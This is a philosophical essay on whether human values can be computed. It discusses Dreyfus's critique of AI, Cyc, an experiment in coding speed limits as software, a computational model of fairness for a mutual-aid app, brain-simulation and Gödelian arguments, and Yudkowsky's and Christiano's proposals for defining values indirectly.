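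Dreyfus starts from a distinction by Satosi Watanabe, a pattern recognition researcher, who wrote that a person has values while a machine has objectives. People have objectives too, but they derive them from their values, which are less specific and partly emotional, and they can override them. Ruth's objective might be to reach the hospital by six. If Paul is asleep when she arrives, she may leave a note and go, because she cared about him, not about being in the building. A machine can pursue an objective as well as a person can once somebody has supplied the utilities and probabilities, but Watanabe thought it could never reach the values those utilities come from.

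He also argued that intelligence needs values because, as a matter of logic, any two objects share the same number of predicates. For example, "Ruth promised" and "Ruth went" can be combined logically in sixteen ways. Exactly four of these are true of both a Ruth who promised and went and a Ruth who promised and stayed at home: "she promised", "she promised or went", "she promised or didn't go", and the combination that is true whatever happens. Exactly four are also true of both the Ruth who promised and went and a Ruth who did neither. Counting shared predicates therefore can't make one pair more alike than the other. Anyone who finds one pair more alike is treating some predicates as more important.

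Dreyfus thought that Watanabe had noticed a real difference without explaining it. Watanabe's account does not show that values are more than vague objectives, and a program could store a vague objective as a region on a scale instead of a point. It could also store a weight for each predicate. Dreyfus blamed the word "value", which suggests that mattering is one more property of an object, like its colour or hardness, that somebody could add or take away.

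Dreyfus preferred to speak of *concerns*, which he said organise a person's experience instead of appearing in it as objects. When Ruth walks on to the ward worried about Paul, the untouched lunch and the drawn curtain stand out at once. She doesn't first list everything in the room neutrally and then mark some items as important. To a fire inspector, the same curtain might matter because it hides an exit. Dreyfus draws here on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that a tool is either in its place or lying around, and that neither is simply a matter of its position in space.

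In Dreyfus's view, concerns can do this only because people don't normally look at them. Once someone treats a personal concern as an object to study and choose, he wrote, it loses its grip and becomes one more option to accept or reject. That may happen sometimes, though people also examine their friendships and go on caring about them. The argument also applies only when Ruth inspects her own worry. A nurse could describe what Ruth is worried about, and how it affects what she notices, without the worry losing its grip on Ruth.

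Dreyfus thought that a table of values has to be specific, whereas people make their concerns only as specific as the situation demands. Ruth wants to be a good friend to Paul. She doesn't have to decide whether that includes feeding his cat until he asks her, and before then there may be no answer for a table to record. Dreyfus added that a concern guides a person at every moment, while a program has to check its table at set intervals to measure its progress and choose its next step. Simon and a colleague, Walter Reitman, had written programs in which "emotions" could interrupt one task to start another, but Dreyfus objected that real emotions accompany thinking and guide it.

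This last contrast is weak, because a programmer can make the intervals as short as the machine allows, or have the program weigh all its input according to its current goals. Here Dreyfus does seem to have judged all possible programs by the most obvious ones. His point about specificity is harder to answer, and he supported it with an account of how people come to know what they need.

### Needs that people discover by satisfying them

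Dreyfus wrote that people who feel a need often don't know at first what they need. They are restless and try things until something satisfies them, and then it seems to be what they wanted all along. Suppose Paul is uneasy one evening. He tries the radio, then a book. Then a nurse sits down to chat, and he relaxes and realises that he wanted company. He didn't discover this by comparing the chat with a description of his need, because he had no such description. Dreyfus called this "creative discovery", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Samuel Todes. On this account, Paul already had a need before the chat, but it wasn't yet specifically a need for company.

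His main example is falling in love. A man falls in love with a particular woman, but he didn't need her in particular before. Once he has found the relationship satisfying, he becomes a person who needs her specifically, and he can only see himself as having lacked her all along. Dreyfus says that the world then takes on a new order of significance, which the man has neither simply found nor arbitrarily chosen. A list of all his needs a year earlier couldn't have included this one, and nobody could have inferred it from his concerns at the time.

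Dreyfus thought that whole societies change in the same way. He wrote that Christianity made possible a kind of love that hadn't been possible in ancient Greece, and that heroism came under suspicion as a form of pride. He compared this with scientific revolutions as described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. After such a revolution, scientists disagree with their predecessors even about what the data are, so the two groups share no neutral set of facts. Dreyfus concluded that people have no fixed nature that a programmer could write down.

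One can accept the example but draw a smaller conclusion from it. Perhaps the man's character and history already made it true that he would love this woman if he met her, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Dreyfus argued only that the man's earlier *concerns* didn't settle the matter. Facts about his brain and hers could still have settled it. If so, a complete book of facts would have contained the answer, even though the man couldn't have known it.

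### Representing what is vague or changing

In the conclusion that follows his ninth chapter, Dreyfus claims that a digital machine cannot simulate indeterminate needs because it exists only as a series of determinate states. Papert had already called this kind of reasoning a pun. The letter *x* is a definite symbol, but it can stand for an unspecified number. Similarly, a computer in a definite state can represent a 30% chance of rain.

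A program could treat Paul's restlessness like the weather. Suppose it starts with the invented probabilities in the second column below and estimates of how likely a chat is to settle him in each case. When he relaxes after the chat, the program multiplies the two figures in each row and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| What Paul needs | Probability before the chat | Chance that a chat settles him | Probability after he relaxes |
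|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Quiet | 30% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Food | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| News from home | 10% | 30% | 7.5% |

So vagueness and change alone don't prevent a program from representing a need. Dreyfus could object that the table misrepresents Paul, because its percentages express an observer's uncertainty about a need that is already definite, while Dreyfus thought the need itself was still open. But a different program could cover that case by letting each satisfaction change what will satisfy Paul next time.

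The list of possible needs is more of a problem. Helping the man in the next bed with a crossword might turn out to settle Paul, but it isn't in the table. A program could add new rows, but it would need some sign that a new activity had satisfied him, such as a slower pulse. Dreyfus would say that choosing this sign brings back the fixed criterion that people do without. But people may not do without one, since their satisfaction may depend on an equally fixed signal in the body. If it does, the man in love and the program differ in how many things can set off the signal, and Dreyfus gives no reason why a program couldn't come to respond to as many.

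### Whether computers care

The American philosopher John Haugeland, whom Dreyfus thanks in the book, made a related point more bluntly when he said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. A machine could describe everybody's concerns correctly and still have none of its own, just as the nurse's notes record Paul's concerns without having any. A creature can also have concerns without being able to represent someone else's, as a cat does when it minds being hungry but can't represent Paul's disappointment.

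Papert noticed how easily people slide from asking whether a machine could do some task to asking whether it would have an inner life like ours. His Aunt Agatha said honestly that machines couldn't be like her because they don't love or make jokes. He had more respect for her than for philosophers who looked for technical reasons to agree with her.

For Dreyfus, though, the questions are connected. If only a creature with needs can tell what is relevant, then a machine that cares about nothing will also misrepresent what people care about. N. S. Sutherland, a psychologist he quotes, thought the opposite. He called hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain "parochial" drives, and said one could imagine intelligent systems without any of them. The performance of machines without needs can help to resolve this disagreement. If a program with no needs of its own reliably picked out what mattered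 to Ruth and Paul, it would show that a machine can represent what people care about without caring about anything itself.

### Rules for ethics in machines

In their 2022 conference paper *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson start from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, as Dreyfus did, but reach a different conclusion. They open with a story by the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, she told her young sons not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the dining table, because she hadn't thought to forbid it.

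Seo and Thorson accept that every rule relies on further rules, but they don't think this stops a computer from using one. They treat a rule as a procedure with blanks in it. "Don't take things from a shop without paying" applies once other procedures, many of them unconscious in people, have filled in the blanks by establishing that this is a shop and these are its goods. So a program can in principle contain ethical rules, though it is much harder to know whether somebody has put in the right ones.

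Seo and Thorson illustrate the difficulty with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. He had orders to report any launch to his superiors, but he doubted that the alert could have passed so many safety checks so quickly, and he reported a malfunction instead. He knew he was right only about 23 minutes later, when there had been no explosions. Seo and Thorson think that some set of rules would reproduce his decision, but they ask how a programmer could have identified those rules. In the terms used for Ruth's case, the right response may be computable even if nobody can specify it in advance.

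Seo and Thorson use Wittgenstein's pupil, who continued the series with 1004 and 1008, to distinguish behaviour that rules govern from behaviour that follows rules. A falling rock obeys physical laws and can't make a mistake, whereas someone working out a tip can make one, and other people can correct her. If people followed a rule whenever they thought they did, nobody could get it wrong, so rule-following requires a community that uses the rule and can object. Seo and Thorson conclude that two language models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C, were governed by rules but didn't follow them. Both had learned from a fixed collection of past text and took no part in the discussions through which people maintain and revise ethical rules, so the rules they learned could go out of date.

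That is a sound warning about any code that nobody maintains, but it doesn't settle which community should make the corrections. Seo and Thorson mention disagreements over abortion, capital punishment and face masks. On a smaller scale, Ruth's family might excuse her while everyone on the ward blames her. A machine that consulted both groups would learn that they disagree, but not who was right.

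They think someone could build a machine that did take part in such discussions, and this worries them too. It would probably reason far faster than people, and its owners could copy it cheaply, so machines might soon contribute most of the discussion. Ethical language might then drift towards whatever is easy for machines to compute. A machine could then agree with its community about Ruth because machines had changed what the community meant by "wrong".

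## Attempts to write common sense, law and values as explicit rules

Dreyfus thought nobody could write down what people know about everyday life as a list of facts. Minsky had estimated that a million elements of knowledge would be enough even for great intelligence. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started writing such a list at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and about ten years later moved it to his own company, Cycorp.

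### Forty years of common sense

Lenat wanted Cyc to contain what people need to know before they can understand an encyclopedia. This includes facts too obvious to appear in one, such as that parents are older than their children and that people who leave a room are no longer in it.

Cyc's staff wrote such things as logical formulas, called assertions. Slightly simplified, two of them might look like this:

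- `(isa Rex Dog)`: Rex is a dog.
- `(genls Dog Mammal)`: every dog is a mammal.

From these assertions, Cyc could infer that Rex is a mammal. Others were general rules, such as "if x is a parent of y, then x is older than y". The language could also express that a person believes or wants something. Cyc could represent Paul's hope that Ruth will come, which Russell struggled to analyse, as a relation between Paul and the statement "Ruth will come".

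Each assertion belonged to a context, which Cyc's makers called a *microtheory*. "Dracula is a vampire" is true in the context of Bram Stoker's novel, and "there are no vampires" in that of ordinary life. Assertions had to be consistent within a context, but two contexts could contradict each other. This partly answers Dreyfus's point that facts mean different things in different situations. But something still has to select the right context, and if a rule does it, the regress of rules starts again.

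In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat described using Cyc to search for pictures by their captions. A search for a happy person could find a picture of a man watching his daughter learn to walk, although the caption said nothing about happiness. Cyc could infer that the man was happy from the knowledge that parents love their children and that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone. Later, the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to help medical researchers search patient records.

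Yuxi Liu's critical history, *Cyc: Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI* (2025), reports that Cyc accumulated about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly seven dollars per assertion. Cyc has three times as many assertions as the ten million elements in Minsky's higher estimate, which he gave for readers who doubted his original figure, though a Cyc assertion may be smaller than what Minsky meant by an element.

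Lenat had expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading. Liu found no public evidence that it ever became generally intelligent, and complained that Cycorp was too secretive for outsiders to judge. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos also considers the project a failure.

Lenat defended Cyc until his death in 2023. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, published that year, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc, unlike today's language models, can show every step of its reasoning and let people check where each piece of knowledge came from. They admitted that a logic expressive enough for everything people can say in English normally makes reasoning far too slow, but said that Cyc had ways around this.

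Cyc might have fallen short because the list of common-sense facts has no end, as Dreyfus could say. It's also possible that the list is finite and Cycorp wrote only part of it, or that Cyc had the knowledge it needed but failed to find it in time. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of assertions. Knowing whether Cyc's mistakes became rarer as it grew would help, since a finite list should eventually need fewer additions, but I don't know of any published record that would settle this.

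Cyc also tests the claim about values only indirectly, because its makers mostly recorded what people know. A finished Cyc could contain the fact that people mind when their friends break promises, but still have no rule for deciding whether Ruth wronged Paul.

### Fifty-two versions of the speed limit

A speed limit is much easier to write down than common sense. It involves two numbers, and in many places it doesn't matter whether the driver meant to exceed it. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti reported an experiment on turning speed limits into programs, in a paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

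Fifty-two programmers took part, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that they were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks for the task. Each student received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of the speed limits along the route. Working alone, each wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets.

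The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. They gave the third group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and explained it in person.

All the programs processed the same hour-long drive. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, some issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. To see how this can happen, suppose a car's sensor takes one reading per second on a road with a 50 mph limit. The car does 52 mph for 90 seconds, slows to 49 for five seconds, and then does 53 for a minute.

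| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 150 |
| Each unbroken spell above the limit | 2 |
| Each journey with any speeding | 1 |
| Each spell more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

The four programs have the same speed for the car in every second, but they differ on where one offence ends and the next begins, and on whether a small excess matters. An officer with a speed gun takes a few readings and usually ignores the first few miles per hour over the limit, so lawmakers had little reason to settle either question.

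Part of the spread in the experiment came from its design, because students who had to enforce the intent of the law would be expected to issue fewer tickets than students who had to enforce the letter. The results from the group given a specification are more informative, because their programs still differed, though less, even when everyone worked from the same checked document.

Even so, the students had no legal training, and better authors might have written a better specification. A legislature could also settle each open question, for example by ruling that an unbroken spell of speeding counts as one offence. The experiment therefore shows that the existing law doesn't determine a program, but leaves open whether someone could write a speeding law that does.

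Some leniency is already written into code. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) mention in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A similar margin could help with a problem in the experiment, where the Prius exceeded the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit.

Excuses that nobody has thought of yet are harder to write in. Suppose the ward rings to say that Paul is dying, and Ruth speeds to the hospital. A police officer who stops her can hear why she is speeding and let her go. Hartzog told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires people to predict such circumstances before the system starts running. He and his co-authors later argued that legislators write laws on the unstated assumption that enforcers will sometimes be lenient. They divide enforcement into detecting offences,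 judging guilt and carrying out punishment, and recommend that a government automating one stage deliberately preserve human judgement in another.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, according to Robohub, and the one who said yes wanted a secret exception for herself. McDowell had predicted something like this when he wrote that rules, applied mechanically, would sometimes seem wrong to the person who wrote them. But the programmers may also have said no simply because they dislike speeding tickets.

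Researchers who have worked with longer laws report similar gaps. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found that a road transport regulation that machines are supposed to enforce was logically ambiguous. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian statute on financial products, explain that people used to regard such work as literal translation, but that researchers now doubt the value of this approach and are trying other ways of interpreting the text. The Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) summarises research by Ben Green and colleagues, who found that computer scientists and lawyers think so differently that translating law into software easily produces errors and distorts policy.

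One response is to automate only precise laws. Some scholars consider tax law suitable because it consists largely of formulas, and criminal law unsuitable because it depends on judgements of blame. This seems sensible, but a law that looks precise, as the speed limit did, can still need interpretation when it is turned into code.

### Fairness in a mutual-aid app

A programmer who wants to encode fairness starts with only the word, without a legally fixed number like the one the speeding programmers had. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024; revised February 2026) proposes a general method for turning such words into something a computer can check.

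Their model represents a value as a diagram with the abstract word at the top. Lines lead down to more specific ideas, and from those to *properties*, which are conditions that a program can check. Some of the labels are evaluative, but the properties at the bottom can be purely descriptive. Each item also has an importance, which in their example ranges from −1 for something people oppose to 1 for something they strongly support.

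Osman and d'Inverno's main example comes from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party or getting someone to cover a shift at work. The first community to adopt it was a group of single mothers, who wanted to stop members from asking for help without ever offering any. For them, fairness meant balanced give and take. Osman and d'Inverno express this as the property that members don't ask for help more often than they volunteer.

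They then discussed the app with a community that supports older people and found the property unsuitable, because the older people would mostly ask for help without volunteering, and nobody thought that was unfair. In this community, fairness meant sharing the work equally among the volunteers. A program can check that too, by measuring how far the distribution of tasks is from equal and requiring the difference to stay below a chosen threshold.

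| Property | Importance for the single mothers, after they revised their list | Importance for the older people's community |
|---|---|---|
| Requests are in proportion to offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| Requests are in proportion to times chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers share the work equally | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The second row is there because not everyone who offers help gets chosen. Osman and d'Inverno imagine an app that counts only the times a member was chosen. Some members volunteer repeatedly but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help. To fix this, the designers count offers as well.

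The model scores how well a community lives up to a value by multiplying each property's degree of satisfaction by its importance and averaging the results. In one example, requests are moderately in balance (0.5), with an importance of 1, and the work is shared well (0.9), with an importance of 0.5. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475. With these importances, a community that fully satisfied both properties would score 0.75. These figures are illustrative, and the paper doesn't test whether members agreed with such scores.

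These properties leave out much of what people mean by fairness. Counting requests treats borrowing six chairs as equal to asking someone to work a whole shift. A mother who is ill for a month will ask often and offer little, so she will look greedy. Someone else could keep her record balanced by offering help only when she knows nobody needs it.

The designers could add properties for each of these cases. The model places no limit on how complex a property can be, and properties can also apply to actions themselves, such as a ban on lying whatever the outcome. But somebody has to notice that a property is missing. The older people's community rejected the first definition because they could see that it was unfair, not because it failed another property on the list. Nobody wrote the property they wanted instead until afterwards.

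Osman and d'Inverno accept that a machine may need only the properties, and they keep the abstract words in the diagram so that people can discuss whether the properties are right. They leave some words, such as "fair reward", without a property for now. Their longer paper on the same model, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), reports that firefighters in Costa Rica hold very different values from firefighters in Catalonia. Osman and d'Inverno are working with doctors in Barcelona to define four values from medical ethics, including autonomy and justice.

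The model fits Väyrynen's suggestion that evaluative words follow descriptive patterns once the context is fixed. Within one uHelp community, a short condition may match what members mean by "fair" in most cases. But the model doesn't determine which condition suits a community that hasn't been consulted. A complete code for fairness would have to cover such communities too, and success with two communities is little evidence that a complete code exists.

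In practice, the people concerned agree on the abstract ideas, and engineers then write the properties. The engineers therefore do much of the interpretation, just as the students who wrote the speeding programs did. AI companies have also tried giving language models their values as ordinary text, which leaves much of the interpretation to the model.

### What explicit rules are good for

Explicit rules can be useful even when they are incomplete. A driver who gets 150 tickets for one journey can ask to see the program, find the line that treats every reading as an offence, and argue that it is wrong. She couldn't do this with a trained network, because it consists of billions of numbers and has no such line. The program also treats every driver the same way, so if a rule is too harsh, everyone can see how harsh it is, and a single correction fixes it for all of them.

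People can also prove things about explicit rules. A proof about a tax program can cover every possible household, while testing it on a thousand households can't guarantee that it will work for the next one. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code that is well suited to such proofs. M++ is also meant to follow the tax code clause by clause, which should make the program easier to maintain because programmers know where to look when a clause changes. Some AI researchers hope to prove similar guarantees about the safety of AI systems.

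Such a proof shows that the program does what the formal rules require, but not that the formal rules match the law. The mismatch often arises earlier, when the law is translated into code. According to *Catala* (2021), French government lawyers turn a statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers then write code from the specification, often without looking at the statute. Catala is a programming language meant to prevent this. A lawyer and a programmer go through the text of the law together and write the code for each passage next to it. The language also handles general rules with exceptions, which are common in statutes.

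Writing rules in a formal language can be worthwhile even if nobody runs the program. *Programming Languages and Law* argues that turning a body of law into a programming language forces people to understand it much more deeply. The speeding experiment supports this, since few people would have asked how many offences one drive contains if nobody had tried to program the answer.

A mismatch in Osman and d'Inverno's paper illustrates both the strength of explicit rules and the limits of proof. Under its rule for give and take, as described in words, members shouldn't ask for more help than they volunteer. But the printed formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be *greater* than 1, which is the reverse. Suppose Ruth asks for help eight times and offers it twice, while Paul asks twice and offers eight times. Ruth's ratio is 4, which satisfies the formula, and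 Paul's is 0.25, which doesn't. If the highest possible ratio is 10, the paper's scoring rule gives Ruth about +0.33 and Paul −0.75.

One could easily prove that a program computes this formula correctly, but anyone who compares the formula with the sentence it is meant to express can see the mistake. Swapping requests and offers almost fixes it, but a member who asks exactly as often as she offers would still fail the formula while obeying the rule as stated in words.

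## Whether some program must match human judgement

Lenat's staff and the students who programmed the speed limit tried to turn what people know or want into explicit rules. It might be possible to skip that step. Paul reaches his verdict on Ruth with his brain, and a program that copied his brain closely enough would reach the same verdict, even if nobody could state the rule it followed. If so, human verdicts are computable, although attempts to write down the rules behind them have gone badly.

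### Copying the brain

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's brain produces their moral verdicts.
2. A brain is a physical system.
3. For any physical system, some program can simulate it as closely as anyone needs.
4. Therefore, for any person, some program gives that person's verdicts.

Nobody can simulate a human brain yet, but the argument needs only that such a program exists.

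The first premise leaves out the rest of the body. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a post on a personal blog, points out that hunger makes people less charitable, and that its author thinks best on a walk or face down on a couch. A defender of the argument can extend the simulation to Paul's body, his bed and the ward, which makes the program much larger but doesn't change the reasoning.

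People who believe that an immaterial soul guides the brain will reject the second premise. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a plan for a machine that would serve what people really want, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested a way to test it. If people make moral judgements using "hidden superpowers of carbon atoms", he wrote, the machine will detect that it can't predict those judgements, and the project will fail early and harmlessly. But the machine could also fail to predict them for other reasons, such as a poor model of the brain, so its failure would not prove that such powers exist.

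The third premise needs more care, because small errors in a simulation can grow. Weather forecasts become unreliable within a few weeks, and a simulated Paul might likewise come to differ from the real one. Chance may also affect what neurons do, in which case a program could compute only how likely each verdict is. But these problems mostly affect borderline cases, where a few stray molecules could change Paul's verdict and he has no settled view for a program to match. If he would condemn Ruth on any ordinary morning, a slightly inaccurate copy of him would condemn her too.

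Physics might also contain processes that no program can simulate. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation allows this in theory. In their example, a program can compute the starting wave to any accuracy, but no program can do the same for the wave a moment later. However, the starting wave has to be unnaturally jagged, and there is no sign that brains depend on anything like it.

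### Penrose's objection

The British physicist Roger Penrose argued that brains do use physics that no program can simulate. He presented the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931:

1. Suppose some program F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that mathematicians can establish.
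2. Gödel's method produces a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then G is true and F doesn't prove it.
3. Mathematicians who follow Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So mathematicians can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the first step.
5. Therefore no program matches mathematicians, and their brains must use physics that no program can simulate.

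Most critics attack the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that much itself. To establish G outright, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. A program that matched a human brain might have billions of settings, and nobody could check it. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that matched them exactly might not be consistent. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he was concerned with what they can establish beyond doubt. But their most careful reasoning could still follow a consistent program, even if they couldn't tell that it was consistent.

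Penrose's argument also depends on new physics, because ordinary computers can simulate known quantum physics, although very slowly. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the new physics acts on quantum states in tiny tubes inside neurons. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect thought. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions.

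If Penrose is right, the third premise of the argument from the brain is false. A program might still match Paul's verdict on Ruth without simulating him, because Penrose's argument is about arithmetic and gives no reason to think that moral verdicts depend on the same ability.

### Whose verdicts the program gives

If the argument from the brain succeeds, it shows that for each person there is a program that matches their judgement. Paul condemns Ruth and Ruth's sister excuses her, so their programs would give different results, and the existence of these programs doesn't show who is right.

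In the discussion of *Morality Isn't Logical*, Bensinger asked what objection could rule out a program for "fair" and "unfair" without also ruling out one for "delicious" and "distasteful". If the argument from the brain works, there is no such objection, because the argument applies to every judgement people make. For the same reason, it doesn't show anything specific to values. An astrologer's brain is as physical as Paul's, so some program gives all her predictions, but this doesn't make them any more accurate.

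Even a program that simulates only one person may give different answers about the same case. If Ruth's sister would reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she heard the arguments, a good simulation of her would too. Somebody would still have to decide which answer counts as her view.

### Counting verdicts

Counting seems to favour the other side, because most ways of assigning verdicts to infinitely many cases match no program. To see why, number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and do the same with all the cases that a finite text could describe. Keep only the programs that answer "wrong" or "not wrong" in every case, and write their answers in a table. The first few rows and columns might look like this:

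| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **wrong** | wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| Program 2 | not wrong | **not wrong** | wrong | wrong |
| Program 3 | wrong | not wrong | **wrong** | not wrong |
| Program 4 | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | **not wrong** |
| Reversed diagonal | not wrong | wrong | not wrong | wrong |

The bottom row is the diagonal with each answer reversed. It differs from program 1 on case 1, from program 2 on case 2, and so on for every program, so no program gives these verdicts. The method works on any numbered list, even one that includes the bottom row, so the possible assignments of verdicts far outnumber the programs.

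The counting argument shows that values *could* be uncomputable, but it gives no reason to think that they are, because human verdicts aren't a random choice from all the possible assignments. For nearly all numbers between 0 and 1, no program can keep printing the correct decimal digits forever, yet a short program can do this for one third, and another can do it for π. Nearly all assignments of verdicts are also chaotic, and nobody would recognise them as a morality.

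If the number of cases is finite, the verdicts must be computable, because a program can look them up in a table. Suppose every case description is at most 1,000 characters long, using 30 different characters. There are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ such texts, most of them gibberish. Some table contains the correct verdict for each text that makes sense, and a program that included this table would never be wrong.

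This does little to support the claim about values, because the table would exist even if somebody had settled every verdict by tossing a coin. It would also need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), and whoever filled it in would already need to know all the verdicts. A table of Paul's past verdicts would fit on a laptop, but it wouldn't include his next one, and his past verdicts are consistent with many possible future ones, just as past answers were consistent with both plus and quus.

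So the useful question is whether a program of manageable size could judge new cases. The argument from the brain does seem relevant to this, because Paul judges new cases with a brain that weighs about 1.5 kilograms.

### Defining values by pointing at people

If people can't list their values, they might define them by referring to the people who hold them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended such theories to designers of intelligent machines because human values are complex and hard to specify. On these theories, what is good for people depends on what they would prefer under ideal conditions.

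Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. A machine with a model of Fred's brain and knowledge of the boxes could work this out.

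Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to the whole of humanity and corrects for more than ignorance. The table lists the main clauses of Yudkowsky's definition, with examples from Ruth's case.

| Yudkowsky's phrase | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct people's mistakes about facts | Ruth thinks Paul has plenty of visitors, but he has none |
| "thought faster" | Give people more time and ability to think | With another week, Ruth would have seen that she could visit on her way home from work |
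| "were more the people we wished we were" | Discount desires that people wish they didn't have | Ruth stayed away out of resentment, and hates that in herself |
| "had grown up farther together" | Include the effects of living among others | Ruth talks about friendship with Paul and other people for years |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Leave open what people haven't decided | Ruth might become very sociable or very solitary, so the machine waits |
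| "cohere rather than interfere" | Act where people's wishes agree | Nearly everyone wants sick friends to have company |

The last two clauses let people's improved wishes determine how the machine extrapolates and interprets their wishes, and even whether it should continue.

Yudkowsky expected the results to be uncertain. He used *spread* to mean unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* meant self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain if they didn't get one. *Distance* meant how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He wanted the machine to give more weight to distant future selves' objections than to their requests. He thought an 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes,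 but not filling everyone's life with them. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine was supposed to stop safely instead of guessing.

The definition lists no values, so it avoids the problem of leaving one out. But it isn't a program, because Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would do "something complicated" with its knowledge of Fred's brain and left that step for later.

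### Christiano's more exact version

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered a more exact definition. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what to value instead of telling it what to value. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, didn't think his proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible. It works like this:

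1. Scan a person's brain in great detail. Define H as the model of the brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain the scans.
2. Define T as an imaginary computer with unlimited time and memory, which H can use.
3. Let H work with T for as long as it takes to decide what should be done.
4. When H has finished, it produces a number, U.
5. Build an AI whose goal is to make U as high as possible.

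In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Christiano said that the simulated person would probably start by creating a pleasant workplace and some company, perhaps copies of themselves. The simulated person could also use T to study the AI and choose a higher number if the AI behaved well.

Somebody has to scan the brain, but nobody has to run the search, build T or wait for H to finish. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is easy to define, but nobody can calculate it exactly. People still know a lot about it, such as that it is very large but smaller than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Similarly, an AI that knew a little about people could conclude that torturing them would lead to a low U.

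One reader questioned whether the AI could work this out from the definition. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can recover the scans in practice. They then change H to start by trying every possible set of scans until one produces that code. This defines the same U as before, and people who know where the code came from can still tell that torture would score badly. But an AI with only the definition couldn't learn anything about the person. Christiano had suggested that an AI that couldn't do such reasoning itself could use people's models of one another, or ask them. The reader doubted that the AI could ask a useful question about torture when nobody had formally defined "torture". The example shows that a definition can specify a value exactly and still be useless to a machine that has to act on it.

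The definition would also give U no value if H started a computation that never stopped and waited for the result. Christiano suggested that T could safely allow any computation shorter than, say, a million years. But he wanted H to be able to run computations of any length, and there is no general way to determine in advance whether each one will stop.

### Choosing an idealisation

Someone has to choose the conditions under which people reflect. The blog post that raised the problem of hunger argues that even in Christiano's version, every modelling decision is also an ethical one. A simulated person without hunger would think more clearly, but might lose some of the sympathy that comes from knowing what hunger is like. The designers also have to decide whose brain to scan. According to the post, the proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the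 simulation, which people have thought about much less.

Even descriptions of the same plan differ. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* opens with a shorter list than Yudkowsky's, in which people know what the AI knows, think as fast as it does, and understand and control themselves better. It doesn't mention growing up together. If living among other people made Ruth more forgiving, this omission could change the verdict.

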